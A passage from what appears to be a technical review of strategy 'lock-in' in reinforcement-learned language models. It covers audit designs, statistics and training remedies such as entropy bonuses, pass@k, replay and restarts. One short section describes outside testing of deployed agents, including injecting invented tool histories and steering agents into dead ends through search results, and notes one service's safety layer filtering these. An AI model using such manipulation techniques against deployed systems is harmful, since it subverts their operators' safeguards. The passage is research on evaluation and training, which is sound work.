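| Told to use the alternative | 124 (62%) | 194 (97%) |
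| Told to use its usual strategy | 86 (43%) | 2 (1%) |

The alternative solves 21 percentage points more problems than the model's own choice. The standard error of this difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.41 \times 0.59}{200} + \frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{200}} \approx 0.049$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 9.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 11 to 31 points. The alternative also beats the instructed version of the usual strategy by 19 points, with an interval of about 9 to 29, so receiving an instruction doesn't by itself explain the gain.

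Using the same 200 problems in both conditions would usually give a more precise estimate. Suppose the alternative solves 60 problems that the model's own choice misses, and misses 18 that the model's own choice solves. The difference is still 21 points, but the interval narrows to about 13 to 29. The 18 problems also show where the usual strategy is worth keeping.

The developer then lets the model try again on problems where the checker has rejected its first answer. If the model uses the alternative in only 5% of these second attempts, that is good evidence of in-task lock-in.

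To test for training lock-in, the developer should also continue training under the same reward for a stated number of updates, with several seeds. If the alternative appears in 3% of rollouts, about 22% of groups of eight would contain it, so training still has some chance to reinforce it. If its share stays near 3%, the model is locked in for that training budget. If the share rises steadily and the score rises too, the model was only learning slowly.

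### Results that would point to another explanation

With other results, the same audit would lead to a different diagnosis.

| Invented result | More likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The alternative solves only 25%, and other instructions, openings and brief fine-tuning don't help | Missing ability |
| The alternative solves 62%, but the reward used in training scores its answers lower | Wrong reward |
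| The alternative solves 43%, two points more than the model's own choice | Reasonable preference, or a difference too small to detect |
| The alternative solves 62% but uses twice as many tokens, and two attempts with the usual strategy solve 65% | Reasonable preference, if a checker can pick the right answer |

In the third row, the interval runs from −8 to 12 points, so the test can't rule out a useful gain. Detecting a 5-point difference with 80% probability would take about 1,500 problems per condition.

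*Select and Improve* (2026) shows how a missing ability can resemble lock-in. It trained some models to reason only forwards, some only backwards and some both ways, then applied reinforcement learning. On harder problems, the forward-only models stopped improving at about 60% and the backward-only models at about 50%. Models that knew both strategies became nearly perfect because RL taught them which to use. The single-strategy models' reward curves went flat, as a locked-in model's might, but these models had no better strategy to choose.

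### What can an outsider establish?

Someone who can only send prompts to a model can run much of the audit. They can compare the strategy the model chooses with one they request, alter the problems, change the opinion the user expresses, and score the answers with their own checker. If the model is an agent, they can also give it a new instruction midway through a run or replace the replies to its questions with "Unknown". These tests can show that a model keeps using a strategy that scores worse on the tester's own measure, even though it can carry out a better one.

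An outsider can't show that the model is locked in under its training reward, which they usually don't know. They also can't show that reinforcement learning caused the model's habit, that further training would leave it in place, or that training with another seed would produce it again.

Some services block parts of the test. Xiao and Yu could not run the dead-end comparison on Claude Fable 5 because its safety layer filtered out invented tool histories. They also tried steering agents into dead ends through the search results, but many trials ended before the agent could switch. If a service hides the model's reasoning, an outsider may also miss strategies the model tried and dropped before answering.

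An outsider with access to a model's weights can supply the opening of a response, measure token probabilities and continue training, though under a reward of their own choosing. With published checkpoints, such as those of Olmo 3, they can also compare the model before and after each training stage. But with only one published run per stage, they would have to repeat the training to learn how much the result depends on the random seed.

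## Can training be changed so that a model leaves a poor strategy?

Several changes to training help models solve more problems, but few experiments show a model switching from a poor strategy to a better one. Researchers usually measure accuracy or the variety of the text, not which strategy the model used. Most tests use outcome-based RL, and many use only mathematics problems and small models. In experiments described earlier, feedback on individual steps (AREW) and skipping prompts with little reward variance also raised scores.

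In the three-strategy example, the policy uses A 90% of the time, C 9% and B 1%, with rewards of 0.6, 0.2 and 1.0 respectively. A remedy has to work even though ordinary updates make B, the highest-reward strategy, rarer at first, and 92% of groups of eight rollouts don't contain it.

### Keeping choices open

An entropy bonus adds the policy's entropy to what training maximises:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[r] + \alpha H(\pi)$$

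In the example, the bonus changes the score of strategy $i$ by $\alpha\,\pi_i(-\log \pi_i - H)$, which is $-0.227\alpha$ for A, $+0.042\alpha$ for B and $+0.185\alpha$ for C. It raises the score of C, the worst strategy, over four times as much as that of B, the best. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, B's probability falls by 1.6% in the first update, compared with 1.9% without the bonus. B's probability stops falling only when $\alpha$ reaches about 0.08.

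A strong enough bonus would work here, since the optimal policy at $\alpha = 0.1$ uses B 98% of the time. But for language models the bonus usually applies to the next token, so a model can earn it by varying only its wording. A model that always uses A in ten equally likely wordings has an entropy of 2.30, while one that splits evenly among three strategies, with one wording each, has an entropy of 1.10.

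Sinha and colleagues tested GRPO with an entropy bonus in a small grid world with four equally good regions. The bonus did not stop the policy from putting most of its probability on one region.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, apply the bonus mainly where the model faces a real choice. At each position they keep the likeliest tokens that together reach a set probability, and measure how evenly the probability is spread among them. They also compare the top two tokens with a score equal to $2\pi_2/(\pi_1+\pi_2)$, which is 0.8 for a 60–40 split and 0.1 for 95–5. Positions with high scores count more in the average entropy $\bar H$, and training maximises

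$$J_{\text{GRPO}} + \alpha \bar H - \lambda \max(0,\, H_{\text{low}} - \bar H)^2$$

where $H_{\text{low}}$ is a fixed fraction of the average entropy early in training. The last term does nothing until entropy falls below that level.

On five mathematics benchmarks, this method raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy under majority voting from 35.5% with GRPO to 41.6%. Single-answer accuracy rose less, from 30.3% to 32.7%. The right answer was evidently more often the most common one, but we can't tell from this whether the model solved problems in different ways. The method also adds about eight settings for a developer to choose.

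Looser clipping is another way to protect unlikely tokens. Clipping in GRPO normally stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it has grown by a set proportion, often 20%, within one batch, so a token at 1% can rise to about 1.2%. DAPO, a modified version of GRPO, raises the upper limit but not the lower one. If each batch used the full allowance, going from 1% to 50% would take 22 batches with a 20% limit and 16 with a 28% limit. B needs about 450 updates to overtake A in the example, so the clipping limit does not explain why B is slow.

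In *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), using DAPO instead of GRPO raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 34.8% to 44.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base, but only from 44.0% to 45.4% for Qwen3-8B-Base. DAPO also changes how training selects prompts and treats overlong answers, so looser clipping may account for little of the gain. Adding an ordinary entropy bonus to the researchers' own method also helped the smaller model more, with a gain of 6.4 points compared with 0.6 for the larger.

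### Rewarding rare successes

Ordinary training rewards each attempt separately. Pass@k training instead rewards a group of $k$ attempts if at least one succeeds, an idea that Tang and colleagues credit to Chen and colleagues. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] = k\,(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

With $k = 8$, the factor in front of $\nabla p$ is 7.5 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time and almost zero for one it solves 90% of the time. Training therefore concentrates on hard problems, including those that only a rare strategy can solve.

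Within a single problem, however, the factor is the same for every strategy. Suppose the rewards of A, B and C are their success rates on one problem. The policy then succeeds 56.8% of the time and the factor is 0.022, so every score change shrinks to about 1/45 of its previous size. B still loses probability to A, but more slowly.

Pass@k training keeps alternative strategies when different problems need different strategies and the model can't tell which one a problem needs. If algebra solves 60% of problems and geometry solves the other 40%, the best policy for single attempts always uses algebra. The best policy for pass@2 uses algebra 60% of the time, which raises the chance of success in two attempts from 60% to 76% but lowers the chance in one attempt from 60% to 52%.

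An outcome bonus adds reward for results that have rarely come up. In the three-strategy example, a bonus given only to B would have to be about 1.04, more than B's own reward, to stop B from losing probability in the first update. It would also have no effect in the 92% of groups without B.

A bonus for rare outcomes may not encourage strategy B. If algebra and geometry both give the answer 42, a bonus for unusual final answers rewards both equally, and it may mostly reward unusual mistakes. To encourage B, the bonus has to depend on the method, which requires reliable strategy labels.

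The closest experimental evidence is about rare responses, not rare outcomes. Li and colleagues, who simulated the loss of equally good modes, tested a method called Unlikely, which gives correct responses more reward if they were less likely than others in their group. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 36.7% on six mathematics benchmarks before training, 37.9% after training with GRPO and 23.8% after training with Unlikely. An unlikely correct solution can be clumsy or partly lucky, so making such solutions more common could easily lower accuracy.

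### Changing the target

Inverse probability scaling, proposed by Sinha and colleagues, divides each reward by how common its outcome is:

$$\tilde r(o) = \frac{r(o)}{\max(\hat p(o),\, \epsilon)}$$

Here $\hat p(o)$ is the outcome's share of the rollout group, and $\epsilon$ prevents extreme values. With exact probabilities, the score of outcome $i$ changes at the rate

$$r_i - \pi_i \sum_k r_k$$

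In the example, this is +0.98 for B, −1.02 for A and +0.04 for C. At a learning rate of 1, B overtakes A after three updates instead of about 450, although part of the speed-up comes from the updates being larger.

The policy then settles where each strategy's probability is proportional to its reward, at 33% A, 56% B and 11% C. It earns 0.78 on average, more than always using A but less than the 1.0 from always using B. Sinha and colleagues intend this result because they aim to represent many good outcomes rather than find the single best one.

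The improvement over GRPO is also smaller with real groups. If a group contains seven A's and one B, GRPO's normalisation gives B an advantage of +2.65 with or without the scaling. If it contains seven A's and one C, the scaled rewards are 0.69 for A and 1.6 for C, so C's advantage is +2.65 instead of −2.65. The update takes probability from A, which also helps B, but this would happen even if B were no better than A.

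In the grid world, scaling recovered all four good regions, and the distance from the intended distribution fell from 0.028 with GRPO to 0.003. The method needs no second model and adds almost no computation.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, change the target by adding a loss to GRPO. Their method, DMPO, gives each sampled response $i$ a target share based on its reward, and a current share based on its average log-probability per token, $\phi_i$:

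$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{\phi_i}}{\sum_j e^{\phi_j}}, \qquad L = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the target favours high rewards. The aim is to approximate the forward KL divergence, which heavily penalises a policy for leaving out good answers. The squared difference avoids the very large gradients that the forward KL can produce when a response is unlikely.

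DMPO did better than GRPO on hard optimisation problems such as route planning, where many solutions are valid but few are nearly optimal. A score that compares the model's solutions with those of near-optimal solvers rose from 40.1% to 43.9% on problems given as text, and from 38.4% to 43.1% on problems given as images. Performance on mathematics improved by 2.0%. The optimisation results are more relevant to lock-in than a rise in variety would be, because they measure whether the model's solutions were better.

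DMPO's target covers only the responses in the group, so it can't bring back a strategy that no rollout used. DMPO also averages log-probability over tokens, which hides how rare a response is. Suppose responses A and B earn equal rewards and take 1,000 tokens each, and B differs only in one early choice that is 90 times less likely. In a group of seven A's and one B, the target share is 12.5% for every response. The shares computed from the current policy are 12.51% for each A and 12.45% for B, so the loss is almost zero even though the policy rarely samples B. The claim that DMPO eventually samples responses in proportion to their exponentiated rewards therefore doesn't hold for long responses.

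### Supplying what the model rarely samples

Replay can reinforce a strategy even when it no longer appears in rollouts. Li and colleagues sampled 128 solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems from the starting model, and stored up to three correct ones per problem that differed most in embedding. They call the method TAR. During training, it compares each token's probability with what it was at the start:

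$$\delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{start}}(y_t) - \log \pi(y_t)$$

With $b$ as the average of $\delta_t$ over a stored solution and $\phi(x) = \max(1-e^{-x},\, 0)$, the replay loss for that solution is

$$\phi(b)\;\frac{\sum_t \phi(\delta_t)\,\big[-\log \pi(y_t)\big]}{\sum_t \phi(\delta_t)}$$

The loss applies only to solutions that have become less likely, and it raises the probability of the tokens in them that training has made less likely.

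If B has a 1% probability at the start, 128 samples have a 72% chance of including it. Replay could then keep B near 1% while C disappears, which would roughly halve the 450 updates that B needs to overtake A. It wouldn't do more than that, because the loss switches off once B is back at its original probability. The factor $\phi(b)$ also depends on an average over tokens, so if one early choice in a 1,000-token solution becomes 100 times less likely, $\phi(b)$ is only 0.005. Replay might therefore do little when a single decision determines the strategy.

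In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, TAR raised average accuracy from 37.9% with GRPO to 41.2%, and pass@8 from 60.2% to 61.1%. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy hardly changed (24.8% to 24.9%), while pass@8 rose from 45.4% to 46.9%. At most 4% of the starting model's correct solutions became ten or more times less likely. TAR also requires sampling 960,000 solutions before training begins.

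Tang and colleagues use the model's own errors instead. When all eight rollouts for a problem fail, their method, LTE, samples eight more with a prompt that lists the wrong answers and tells the model to avoid them. If some responses were too long, the prompt also asks for concise reasoning. Any correct solutions replace randomly chosen failures in the update. The model has to learn to produce them without the hint, so the update uses the ratio

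$$\rho = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid \text{problem},\, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid \text{hint, problem},\, y_{<t})}$$

and weights each token by $\rho/(\rho+\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is a constant.

| Average over six mathematics benchmarks | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.8% | 44.0% |
| GRPO with extra rollouts, no hints | 36.5% | 41.7% |
| LTE | 39.6% | 49.0% |

The hints evidently mattered more than the extra sampling. Training with LTE took about 30% longer than with GRPO, but LTE was still 4.6 to 5.3 points ahead when Tang and colleagues stopped it early to match GRPO's training time. LTE also beat GRPO by 2.3 points on a set of science questions.

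LTE would rarely help a model whose usual strategy works fairly often. At the example's success rate of 56.8%, all eight rollouts fail in only about one group in 800, so the model almost never gets a hint. LTE suits problems that the usual strategy can't solve. Even on those problems, the hint only lists wrong answers and doesn't suggest another strategy.

### Changing preference training

DPO usually learns from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt. In Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), Lanchantin and colleagues choose the pair differently:

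1. Sample a pool of responses and score each one.
2. Set aside those whose scores are close to the best and those close to the worst.
3. Prefer the most unusual response in the good set to the most ordinary one in the bad set.

A setting $\rho$ determines how close a response's score must be to the top or bottom of the score range. If scores run from 0 to 10 and $\rho$ is 10%, a response needs at least 9 to enter the good set and at most 1 to enter the bad set. "Unusual" can mean unlikely under the model, made up of rare words, or picked out by another language model. The loss is the same as in DPO, with a beta of 0.1.

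On the persona task, where a rule checks the format, DivPO increased the variety of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers by up to 45.6% compared with DPO. On a task asking for five story keywords, variety rose by 74.6% while answer quality, measured by win rate, stayed similar. The story task required 100 sampled responses for each of 5,000 training prompts.

The story experiment is closer to RLHF than the other tests in this section because its scores came from a learned reward model. Slocum and colleagues also trained on preferences when they split the KL penalty into two terms. Both experiments were meant to keep good alternatives, and neither tested whether a model stuck on a worse strategy could leave it.

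DivPO would add little in the three-strategy example. If B appears in the pool, it has the highest score, so ordinary DPO would prefer it too. The methods differ when a rare response scores the same as a common one or slightly lower, so a large $\rho$ can make the model prefer a lower-scoring response.

### Restarting from before the collapse

A developer can also return to an earlier version of the model. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, do this when entropy falls sharply but the reward has stopped changing. With $\bar H_u$ and $\bar a_u$ as moving averages of entropy and answer score at update $u$, the rule checks whether

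$$\bar H_{u-w} - \bar H_u \ge \delta_H \quad\text{and}\quad |\bar a_u - \bar a_{u-w}| \le \delta_a$$

where $w$ is the length of the window. If both conditions hold for several checks in a row, training restarts from a version saved before the fall, with a stronger entropy bonus and a learning rate reduced from 0.000002 to 0.0000015.

In one experiment, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model was trained to answer questions by searching the web and examining images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use. Another language model scored the answers against reference answers, so the reward did not come from human preferences. When training was resumed from step 20, the model's entropy recovered and it did better on validation questions than in the original run.

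This compares one original run with one resumed run. The entropy bonus, the learning rate and the random samples all changed between the two, so we can't tell which change helped. Restarting is also slow in this setting, because generating the 512 rollouts for each step took about 25 minutes on average after the first five steps.

The same rule would trigger if the model had settled on the best strategy, because entropy would fall and reward would level off then too. A restart can waste computation in that case. But if several restarts with more exploration never earn a higher reward, that is some evidence that the original plateau was near the best the model could do.

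### Does more variety include a better strategy?

More varied responses don't necessarily include a better strategy, and some of the models with the most varied responses perform worst. Li and colleagues compared TAR with methods that reward variety directly. DQO rewards each response for how much it adds to the variety of its group, and R1-Zero-Div adds an entropy bonus for correct responses. The table shows the average embedding distance between each model's responses and its pass@8 across the six mathematics benchmarks.

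| Method | Distance, 0.5B | pass@8, 0.5B | Distance, 1.5B | pass@8, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.080 | 44.2% | 0.076 | 59.9% |
| GRPO | 0.057 | 45.4% | 0.055 | 60.2% |
| TAR | 0.073 | 46.9% | 0.064 | 61.1% |
| Unlikely | 0.133 | 40.9% | 0.098 | 56.5% |
| R1-Zero-Div | 0.202 | 18.9% | 0.074 | 59.1% |
| DQO | 0.457 | 29.8% | 0.206 | 56.4% |

In the smaller model, DQO's responses were eight times as far apart as GRPO's, but DQO solved far fewer problems when given eight attempts, even though variety should be most useful with several attempts. Much of the extra variety must have been among wrong answers. Li and colleagues ran the other methods mostly with their recommended settings, which may not suit such small models, so the table is better evidence against treating variety as a goal in itself than against any one method.

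A model can also keep its variety by learning very little. When Li and colleagues replayed every stored solution at full strength, the 1.5-billion-parameter model barely changed during training. Its embedding distance was 0.075, almost the same as before training, and its accuracy was 38.5%, compared with 41.2% for TAR.

The objection doesn't apply to every remedy. Models trained with DMPO found better solutions to optimisation problems, and models trained with LTE solved more mathematics problems, both in one attempt and in several. These results show that training can reach better policies than GRPO found, but they don't show that the models changed strategy, since the models might have carried out their old strategies with fewer mistakes.

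### What can a successful remedy prove about the cause?

Li and colleagues, who developed TAR, attribute the loss of variety to small groups of rollouts. Sinha and colleagues attribute it to maximising expected reward, and Li and colleagues, who developed DMPO, attribute it to the reverse KL divergence. Each group reports that its method beats GRPO, but these results can't settle which explanation is right, because a method can work even if its inventors are wrong about the cause.

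Increasing only the group size would be a more direct test. If small samples are the main cause, most of the loss should disappear with large groups. The loss shrank in a simulation by Li and colleagues, but pass@k improved only slightly when Yue and colleagues increased the group size from 8 to 32 rollouts with a real model.

Replay and hints give somewhat better evidence that search failed, because they use no solutions from a stronger model. The correct solutions in TAR came from the starting model, and those in LTE came from the model in training after it was told which answers to avoid. So at least some better responses were within the model's ability. It is harder to tell what was wrong from methods that change several things at once, such as DAPO and the restart in Long-MDR.

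A researcher could test whether a remedy ended lock-in by measuring how often the model uses the better strategy before and after the remedy, then removing the remedy and continuing training under the original reward. In the three-strategy example, once B is as common as A, ordinary updates make it more common still. If a real model instead returns to its old strategy, then probably either the new strategy earned more reward only while the bonus lasted, or training on other problems is reinforcing the old one.
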